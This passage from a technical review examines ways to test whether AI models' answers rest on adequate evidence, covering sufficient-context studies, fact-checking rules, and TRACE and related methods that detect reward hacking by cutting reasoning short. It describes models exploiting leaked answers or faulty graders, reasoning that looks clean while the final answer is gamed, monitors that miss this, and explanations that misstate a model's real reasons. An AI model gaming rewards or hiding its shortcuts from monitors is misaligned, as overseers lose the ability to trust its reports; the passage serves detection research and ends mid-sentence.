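Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater to label large datasets and tested it on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched the human labels 93.0% of the time when its instructions included a worked example, and 87.0% without one. Checking whether the passages contained the correct answer matched 80.9% of the time, but this requires knowing the answer. The test was small, so the best rater's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%.

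The researchers also split five models' responses by whether people had judged the context sufficient. The table below uses that split to show how a simple flag would have performed. The flag marks every answer a model gave when people had judged the context insufficient. The table leaves out questions the model declined to answer, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that were flagged | Unflagged answers that were wrong |
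|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 of 26 (81%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 62 (15%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 of 24 (79%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 2 of 56 (4%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 of 23 (78%) | 18 of 34 (53%) | 16 of 61 (26%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 of 14 (71%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |

For all five models, flagged answers were wrong much more often than unflagged ones, and for four of the five, most flagged answers were wrong. This is good evidence that human judgments of sufficiency can help predict errors. It does not test the full rule, because people judged everything the model was given, and nobody checked which part was enough for the model. The models are also more than two years old, and the examples were deliberately hard.

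The flag would have worked less well on some larger datasets, where Joren and colleagues used an automatic rater to judge whether the context was sufficient. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o answered 71.9% of questions correctly when the context was sufficient and 59.5% when it was not. Overall, the best models were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context.

Joren and colleagues examined these correct answers and found several explanations:

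- The model already knew the answer. GPT-4o answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no passages at all.
- There were few possible answers, as with a yes/no question or a question about which of two bands has more members.
- The passages supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. For example, they listed a film's actresses, and the model knew which role one of them had played in a television series.
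- The question was ambiguous, and the model guessed what the questioner meant.
- The answer required more steps of reasoning than the definition allows.
- The automatic rater, or the model that graded the answers, made a mistake.

The researchers believe prior knowledge accounts for most of these correct answers, but when they removed the questions that models could answer without passages, the models still got many of the rest right. A flag marks all of these answers the same way, although a lucky guess between two bands is much less well grounded than an answer that combines a passage with a remembered fact.

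### Insufficient evidence and false answers are different problems

A fact-checking system can apply a similar rule automatically by rejecting any verdict that its evidence doesn't visibly support. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examined such a system on 293 claims. The system's rules replaced 24 verdicts with "not enough information", and 14 of those 24 (58%) had been wrong. About a quarter of all the system's verdicts were wrong before the rules were applied, so the rules picked out wrong verdicts much better than chance.

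One badly designed rule caused seven of the ten mistakes. It was meant to check claims about what someone had said, but it also checked the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. Without that rule, 11 of 14 flags would have been correct. The researchers also tested ten models on the same evidence with a slightly different set of rules, and half of the 114 rejected verdicts were right. The same rules can therefore be useful with one model and harmful with another.

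The study also shows why an overseer shouldn't assume that evidence is missing just because a model reports it. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and in 33 of those cases it had all the evidence that the human annotators considered necessary. In 18 of the 33, the rules had overturned the model's verdict, and in the other 15 the model itself had given that answer. For example, when a passage described a film as science fiction, the model did not conclude that it wasn't a horror film. If a model this strict replaces the human raters in the check, it will flag answers that people would accept.

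In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) compared checking whether evidence is sufficient with detecting hallucinations, which are answers that the source material doesn't support. Their system, also called SURE-RAG, judges whether a set of passages, taken together, supports an answer. On a test of sufficiency, it scored 0.895 and GPT-4o scored 0.728. On HaluBench, a hallucination detection test, SURE-RAG scored 0.334 and GPT-4o scored 0.739. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct problems.

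The design of the sufficiency test supports this. Its insufficient examples keep the correct answer but have necessary passages removed, so a perfect sufficiency checker would reject many true answers. The reversal in the scores is weaker evidence, because SURE-RAG was trained on examples like those in the first test, while HaluBench contains longer answers on other subjects. A system trained for both tasks might do well on both.

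The way examples are made can also reveal their labels, as the empty placeholders did in the earlier fact-checking experiments. In a pilot test on scientific claims, a baseline that only measured word overlap between the answer and the evidence scored 1.4 times as high as SURE-RAG. Qiu and colleagues therefore used that dataset only as a cautionary example.

### How many flags would be right?

A rule with impressive accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms if bad answers are rare. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are badly grounded, and that the rule catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the well-grounded answers. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 answers:

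- 50 are badly grounded, and the rule flags 45 of them.
- 950 are well grounded, and the rule flags 95 of them.
- The rule flags 140 answers in total, of which 45, or about 32%, are badly grounded.

In general, if b is the share of answers that are badly grounded, c is the share of these that the rule catches, and f is the share of well-grounded answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

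| Badly grounded | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 6% |

Whether 32% is good enough depends on what happens to flagged answers. If an expert reviews them, the rule is useful because nearly one in three flagged answers is bad, compared with one in 20 overall, and only 5 of the 860 unflagged answers are bad. If the system automatically discards flagged answers, it loses 95 good ones to stop 45 bad ones.

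The last row shows the danger of searching for the smallest possible subset of the input. People would reject most such fragments even when the full input supports the model's answer, as they did with the one-word questions in Feng and colleagues' experiment. A rule that flags nearly every answer catches all the bad ones, but a flagged answer is hardly more likely to be bad than one picked at random.

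The *Sufficient Context* results show how much a flag's reliability depends on the base rate of wrong answers. The five models together gave 406 answers, of which 30% were wrong. The flag marked 62% of the wrong answers and 11% of the right ones, so 71% of the answers it marked were wrong. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and the 62% and 11% rates had stayed the same, 23% of the marked answers would have been wrong.

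An overseer can't assume that the base rate of wrong answers in a test will hold in use. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* was right on 81% of one set of claims when it searched a small collection of relevant passages, but on only 62% of them when it had to search all of Wikipedia.

### Is the check better than confidence or agreement?

Asking people about evidence is expensive, so the check has to add something to cheaper signals. The most obvious of these is the model's confidence. Joren and colleagues tested whether knowing that the context is sufficient helps a system decide when to *abstain*, or decline to answer. They decided against abstaining whenever the context was insufficient, because the models would have lost too many correct answers. Their method works as follows:

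1. Ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. For open models, they generated 20 answers to each question and had the model repeatedly judge whether they were right.
2. Have a smaller model label the context as sufficient or insufficient.
3. Combine the two signals in a simple statistical model that predicts whether the answer is wrong.
4. Abstain if the resulting score is below a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold means fewer answers, but a larger share of them should be correct.

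Combining the sufficiency label with confidence improved Gemma 2's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10% over confidence alone when the model answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 2 showed no gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps. It got only 18.4% of those questions right, and the statistical model gave the sufficiency label no weight.

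SURE-RAG also helped most when the system answered few questions. When it answered 30% of them, the evidence didn't support 16% of its answers, compared with 26% for a simpler method that averaged the scores of separate passages. The advantage had disappeared by the time the system answered 70%, probably because the test didn't contain enough supported answers for any method to do well.

The label was less useful for training. Joren and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer when the context was insufficient. The model then abstained on 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

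These experiments tested whether sufficiency helps predict *wrong* answers better than confidence alone. Confidence is probably worse at identifying badly grounded answers than wrong ones, because a model can be very sure of an answer that rests on a shortcut. Carter and colleagues' networks were slightly more confident on average when given only 5% of a photograph's pixels than when given all of them. An overseer who checked only low-confidence answers to save money would therefore miss many of the badly grounded answers that the check is meant to find.

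Agreement between models has a similar weakness. Carter and colleagues got more accurate classifications by combining several networks, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. But different networks could reach the same answer from different meaningless pixels. Models can also share a mistake. In SufficientFacts, people often rejected evidence that all three models had accepted.

The ten models in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tended to have trouble with the same claims. Of the 215 claims that the annotators considered settled, at least seven models ended with "not enough information" on 26, and none did on 76. This agreement might mean that the evidence for those 26 claims really was inadequate, or that all the models were too strict. The researchers had not checked the evidence in that experiment, so they could not determine which from the agreement alone.

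## Can the check be applied to a model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can test that text much as they would test a photograph or a passage. The evidence subset is the beginning of the reasoning, and model sufficiency is the degree to which the model gives the same answer from that beginning alone as it does from the full reasoning.

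A small sufficient subset means something different in written reasoning than in an image. Carter and colleagues hid most of the evidence when they masked 95% of a photograph, but when researchers cut a model's reasoning short, the model still has the question and any hint in it. If one sentence of reasoning is enough for the model to answer, the answer probably came from the question, the hint or memory rather than from that sentence.

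*Early answering* means cutting a model's reasoning short and making it answer at once. Lanham and colleagues used it in 2023 to measure how faithful a model's reasoning is overall, by checking whether the shortened reasoning led to the same answer as the full text. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) turned it into TRACE, a test of single responses.

### How TRACE works

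TRACE is a method for detecting *reward hacking*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and a grading program rewards the ones it accepts. If the grader has a fault or the prompt leaks the answer, the model can learn to get the reward without solving the problem. Its reasoning may still look ordinary, which leaves little for a *monitor* (a second model that checks the reasoning for signs of cheating) to find. Wang and colleagues assume that a shortcut takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that uses one should be able to get the reward early in its reasoning.

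1. Let the model write its full reasoning and answer.
2. Cut the reasoning at several points, such as after 20% and 40% of its length.
3. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers per cut.
4. Grade these answers and average the rewards.
5. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve. This is the TRACE score.
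6. Flag the response if its score is above the average score of the same model before training.

Suppose two models answer the same problem and the grader accepts both answers. One model works the answer out and the other copies it from a leak. The rewards below are invented.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |
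| Copies the leak | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The area is the sum of the strips under the straight lines that join the points. Each strip is 0.2 wide and as high as the average of its two ends, so the first model's strips have areas of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. If the average before training was 0.35, TRACE flags only the copied answer.

Step 4 uses the same grader as training, with the same faults, so TRACE can also detect a model that has learned to give wrong answers the grader accepts. The threshold in step 6 is less reliable. If the model was already using leaked answers before training, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss some hacks.

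### How well it detects hacking

Wang and colleagues trained small open models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In some versions the prompt gave away the answer, and in others the grader accepted a class of wrong answers. To find out which responses depended on a leak, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. Where the grader was faulty, they graded the same responses again with a sound grader.

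With a leak, these labels identify answers that are correct but badly grounded, which few tests of the flagging rule do.

In tests on a model trained with leaked answers, TRACE had an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, and the monitor had about 0.7. F1 is close to 1 only if a method catches most hacks and most of its flags are right. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When the leak affected only about a quarter of the mathematics problems, TRACE's score still rose above 0.8.

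Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, reran TRACE alongside a monitor and their own method, ConfLens. These are the three methods' F1 scores for one small model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task and shortcut | Monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, disguised leak | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty grader | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
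| Code, open hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, unannounced solution in the prompt | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty grader | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

TRACE did much better than the monitor when training had taught the model to use the shortcut. It did about as well as the monitor with an open hint, which involved no such training. With a slightly larger model, TRACE had a clearer advantage on open hints in mathematics (F1 of 0.740 against 0.632). F1 depends on how common hacks are in the test. If half of the responses were hacks, flagging every response would score 0.67, so scores of around 0.65 may show very little ability to detect hacks.

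The monitors were weak by current standards. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. A newer monitor might notice clues that these missed. Wang and colleagues found that larger monitors caught more, although going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped only a little. But even a better monitor can't find clues that the model never wrote down. On mathematics problems with a faulty grader, for example, the trained models kept their reasoning sound and altered only the final answer.

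Monitors have an advantage with complicated loopholes. When Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, the model had to write out the steps, and the largest monitor could catch the model using it.

TRACE can also help to find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. The language model identified the leak they had planted, but it failed to do so when they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalised high TRACE scores during training, a model would learn to hide the shortcut until its reasoning was complete, though they didn't test this.

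### Measuring commitment without a grader

TRACE needs a grader, and for many questions nobody has one. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, compare each early answer with the model's own final answer instead. At each cut they sample five answers and calculate

c(t) = share of the early answers after t tokens that match the final answer.

The latency is the earliest point at which c(t) reaches 0.8 (four matches out of five), measured as a share of the full reasoning. A low latency means the model settled on its answer early, whether or not that answer was right.

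One small model answered 50 school-level word problems, once normally and once with the correct answer given as a hint. The median latency was 73% of the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. The measure had an AUROC of 0.878, which is the chance that it ranks a random hinted response as earlier than a random unhinted one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

The experiment compared prompts with and without a hint but didn't establish which responses depended on the hint, so the AUROC of 0.878 doesn't show that latency detects bad grounds that well. The model solved 40 of the 50 problems without the hint. In the 40 pairs where it was right both times, the AUROC rose to 0.931, but Zhang and colleagues wouldn't count any of those hinted answers as shortcuts because they require the model to fail when the hint is removed.

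The hint was also stated openly in the prompt, where an overseer could have read it. In the four cases where the model got the answer wrong despite the hint, its responses looked like ordinary uncertainty.

ConfLens doesn't need a grader either. After each step of the reasoning, it measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible answers, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H is 2 bits when four answers are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one answer has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. A low value early in the reasoning suggests that the model has already settled on an answer. In mathematics, this method took 0.35 seconds per response, compared with 3.82 seconds for TRACE.

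Zhang and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in the *correct* answer. This worked very well when a disguised leak supplied that answer (AUROC 0.947) but failed badly when a faulty grader rewarded wrong answers (0.100). Asking the model whether its answer would pass was worse than guessing in five of six settings.

### Early answers with innocent causes

A model that knows the answer will also give it early. In the invented example, such a model might earn the reward in four of five attempts before writing any reasoning, and in every attempt once it has written some. Its area would be 0.98, higher than for the copied answer.

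*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, without planting any loopholes. On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that relies mostly on recall, early answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the match started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' internal activity. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

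TRACE's comparison with the model before training only partly solves this problem. The threshold is an average, so the score for a single easy question can exceed it even if the model could always answer that question. Training without loopholes could also raise the score by making a model better at recalling answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the scores of models trained this way stayed flat, but the researchers had chosen hard problems.

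Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem because a model can guess from the options and then use its reasoning only to justify the guess. A model may also work out the answer in the first third of its reasoning and spend the rest checking it. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much this pattern raises scores on clean questions and adjusting the threshold.

A single step may also state the answer outright, so *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removes any step that is sufficient by itself before looking for a sufficient part of the reasoning.

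Researchers can easily overestimate how often models have the answer before they write. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted a small model from each step of its reasoning and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. From the first step onwards, 61% of responses were more likely than not to end correctly with the model's thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the restarted model could keep reasoning, so a high rate may mean only that it reliably works out the answer. Early answering avoids this ambiguity by allowing no further reasoning.

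### Explanations given with an answer

A model can also explain its answer after giving it, or name the factors that mattered most. Researchers can't test such an explanation by deleting the parts of the input it doesn't quote, because it may not quote any.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, found a way to extend sufficiency to these cases. With highlighted words, one can ask whether the model would give the same output for other inputs containing the same words. With free text, they ask whether it would do so for other inputs that fit the same explanation. The test has four steps:

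1. The model answers a question about an input and explains its answer.
2. The model writes alternative inputs that fit the explanation.
3. The model answers the same question about each alternative.
4. The researchers compare the new outputs with the original one.

Suppose a model flags a card payment as fraud, and its written explanation is that the amount was high and the shop was far from the customer's home. The model then generates ten other payments that fit this description and flags only four. The explanation must have left out something that affected the original decision, even if both stated facts were true.

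Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient by this test, and that larger or more accurate models did little better. They consider the test favourable to the model because the model chooses the alternatives. They also proved that unless an explanation fully determines the output, it can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. A score therefore means little unless researchers specify the range of inputs.

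Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measured the narrower property of how strongly an explanation supports or opposes the model's answer. More than 62% of the explanations were inconsistent with the answer by this measure.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families name the three factors that most influenced each decision. In one task, the models matched a client, described by 18 facts, with a financial adviser. In the other, they rated the risk of a prompt. The researchers then tested whether each factor was sufficient by hiding the others, and whether it was *necessary* by changing it and seeing how often the decision changed.

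| Share of responses in which an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adviser | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The adviser figures overstate how often a model leaves out a factor that is more sufficient than one it cites. They compare the best of 15 uncited factors with the worst of three cited ones, and each score comes from only three trials, so some of these cases would arise by chance alone. The risk figures understate it, because each prompt contained only three or four risks, and a model that cited three could omit at most one. Comparing settings of the same model avoids both problems. As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort went from none to high, the share of adviser choices in which an uncited factor was more sufficient than a cited one fell from 76% to 40%.

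Even evidence that a model quotes directly may have no effect on its answer. *SAE-Audit* (2026) examined predictions of whether clinical trials would be completed. For 37% of trial protocols, one language model gave exactly the same probability after the researchers deleted the evidence it had cited, though some protocols may have contained the same information elsewhere.

A true reason can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails for two independent reasons, that its assets are too high and that it owns a suitable home. A model that mentions only the assets gives a good reason for the refusal, but the family could reduce its assets, reapply and fail again. Across 20 models, 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason had this problem, in that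 the applicant could not succeed by changing the cited facts. Model judges approved nearly all the explanations when asked if the reasons were correct, but a strong judge spotted the problem when asked if acting on the explanation would work. The models in this study explained decisions made by a separate set of rules, so the result doesn't show whether they report their own reasons accurately.

### Correct fact-checks with unnecessary steps

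Long explanations can contain many steps that do nothing for the verdict. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, collected fact-checks from two large models, typically with more than ten steps each. They removed one step at a time and measured the change in a smaller model's confidence in the verdict:

Δ = log P(verdict with all steps) − log P(verdict without this step)

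A step with a negative Δ lowers confidence in the verdict it is supposed to support. In correct fact-checks, most steps had an effect close to zero, and 42.85% had a negative Δ. The share with a negative Δ was almost the same in incorrect fact-checks, at 41.55%, so counting such steps would hardly help an overseer tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

They then kept only the most helpful steps and counted how many were needed to preserve the confidence. Two steps were enough in about 2.8% of correct fact-checks, and four or fewer in about 12.9%. These figures are low partly because the formula is very strict. The logarithm of the probability from the selected steps must be at least 0.99 times the logarithm from all of them. Because logarithms of probabilities are negative, the selected steps must give slightly *more* confidence than the full explanation. If the full explanation gave 0.900,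 they would have to give about 0.901. By contrast, ERASER's measure would count a fall from 0.900 to 0.890 as nearly perfect sufficiency.

Explanations can often be much shorter when the standard is instead whether they are sufficient for a correct answer. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation* (2026) reports that concise explanations often met this standard, although compressing them too much reduced accuracy.

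### What people would have to judge

To apply the full check to reasoning, an overseer could first find the earliest point at which the model reliably gives its final answer. People would then read the question and the reasoning up to that point and say which answer, if any, the reasoning establishes. If the model reliably gave its final answer after 3% of its reasoning but people found nothing to support it until 90%, that would be a sufficiency gap.

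People, like models, can copy a leaked answer if they see one, so the overseer should ask them what the reasoning establishes and not just what the answer is. As with other kinds of evidence, people should also try to answer the question with none of the reasoning and with all of it.

Boppana and colleagues ran a close equivalent, but with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the reader. They gave it the beginning of another model's reasoning, and it either named the answer that model had committed to or replied that there wasn't enough to tell. The second option was meant to make it less likely to solve the question itself.

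They compared how fast the reader's accuracy and the accuracy of early answers rose as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means the two rose at nearly the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

On the recall questions, the models could give their final answers well before the reader could identify them. A rule that flagged every such gap would therefore flag many answers that a model had recalled. On the harder questions, the gap nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but not for GPT-OSS.

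A reader may also struggle to tell which parts of the reasoning mattered. Du and colleagues describe two similar sentences in which a model writes that it may have made a mistake. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other led to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models reading the reasoning identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best performance the measurements allowed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also uses a model as the reader and has it predict the answer from the question and the reasoning.

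In *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), three human experts checked four models' reasoning on 20 science and mathematics problems against reference solutions. They counted how many reference steps each model covered, in order, before it first missed one. This measures how far the reasoning is correct. To measure when it becomes sufficient for a human reader, the experts would need to read it without the reference solution and mark the point at which it settled the answer.

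## Can people predict what a model will say from its explanation?

In human studies so far, explanations have usually helped people predict a model's answers only a little. They often help more when language models make the predictions in place of people, but those models can also make many of the predictions without the explanations.

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. It differs from human sufficiency, which is whether the evidence settles the question, and an explanation can pass one test and fail the other.

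*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of evidence that people would accept but that misleads them about the model. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is not commonly eaten, and that bacon is pork. A reader who accepts this would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

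*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". If the explanation is accurate, anyone can predict exactly when the model will refuse. But the word is a poor reason for refusing, since it also appears in history questions and is missing from many dangerous requests.

### Two kinds of prediction

In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output for a given input. In *counterfactual simulation*, as in the question about pork belly, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input.

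Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation gives away the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They also took three other precautions:

- People made predictions without explanations, then again with them. The difference in accuracy estimates how much the explanations helped.
- The model was right on half of the forward-test inputs and wrong on the other half, so people couldn't do well just by giving the true answer. In the counterfactual test, the change altered the model's output half of the time.
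- People had to predict every output, so a method couldn't score well by covering only a few easy cases.

The second precaution matters because predicting a model's answer is different from answering correctly, and the earlier study of rationale length couldn't separate the two. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scores them separately in a bird-recognition study. A participant who names the right bird when the model names the wrong one has identified the bird but failed to predict the model's answer.

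### The first controlled human study

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten took part twice, and they collected 2,166 responses across 39 tests. One model classified film-review excerpts as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to individual words or facts. Anchor finds a condition under which the prediction will very probably stay the same, so the condition is close to a sufficient evidence subset. Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would reverse the prediction. Composite combines all four.

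The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations. It groups the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
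| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass that threshold by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error were wide, roughly ±8 to 13 points, so some of the other methods may have helped too. Practice may also have caused the gains, because people answered the same items twice and no group repeated the test without explanations.

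Sufficient evidence for an answer doesn't tell people what the model will do without that evidence. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. People then had to predict the rating for a version that began "A teary film" and had two other changed words. Anchor's condition no longer applied, so it didn't help them predict the rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were right.

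Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better from the explanations they rated highly, though the data were too sparse to rule out a modest link.

### Explanations in a model's own words

Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Language models generated new questions related to each explanation. Human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, using common sense to fill in missing facts. The researchers left out questions to which the explanation implied no answer. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer that the annotators inferred.

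On yes/no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the models reasoned before answering or explained afterwards. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. The content of the explanations did affect precision, which fell to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, compared with 83.4% for its normal explanations of the same questions.

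An explanation's precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found it. Disagreement between raters can't fully explain this, because their plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. Asking people whether an explanation is convincing is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will help them predict what the model will say.

### More confidence, little more accuracy

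In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They had 28 people predict how GPT-4, which they called a "robot", would answer follow-up questions to 50 yes/no questions. Participants first saw only the original question and GPT-4's answer, then also saw its explanation.

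Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well. The type of follow-up question made far more difference than the explanation:

| How the follow-up question was made | Without explanation | With explanation |
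|---|---|---|
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Replacing the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

Participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation misled a participant. In it, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, so the participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

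Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges in place of people. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The judges could decline to predict, whereas people had to guess. Before seeing explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one type of yes/no question. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that declining counted as an error. Some of the judges' improvement may therefore have come from attempting more questions.

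On the questions people answered, the language-model judge matched their predictions only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. For yes/no questions, that is weak support for using the judge in place of people.

### Highlighted words and written reasoning

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared highlighted evidence with explanations that models write themselves. They gave three small open models a passage and a question, then had a language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. They used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the gain in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

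| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, across three models |
|---|---|
| Most important word or short phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Important evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

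The words that most influenced a model barely helped the judge predict the model's next answer. A full sentence helped much more, so fragment size affects prediction as well as whether people judge the evidence sufficient. Rewriting the evidence fluently did not make it more useful.

Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge most, but much of what it provided was information about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. The judge needed no special insight into the model to predict that it would decline to answer. Hong and Roth found that reasoning from one model also helped the judge predict the others. The gain from Llama's reasoning was 24.0 points for predicting Llama itself and averaged 18.2 points for predicting the other two models.

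### The positive case

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that models' explanations of their own answers contain useful information about how the models will behave. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were real records of, for example, a patient or an employee, and the models had to predict an outcome such as heart disease or resignation.

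Researchers often create counterfactuals by inserting random words or having a language model edit the text, which can produce impossible cases. Mayne and colleagues instead paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features, except in a dataset of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

1. The model answers the first case and explains its answer.
2. Five other language models see the first case, the answer and the second case. Each predicts the model's answer to the second case.
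3. They predict again after reading the explanation.
4. The model answers the second case, and the researchers score both predictions.

They report the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

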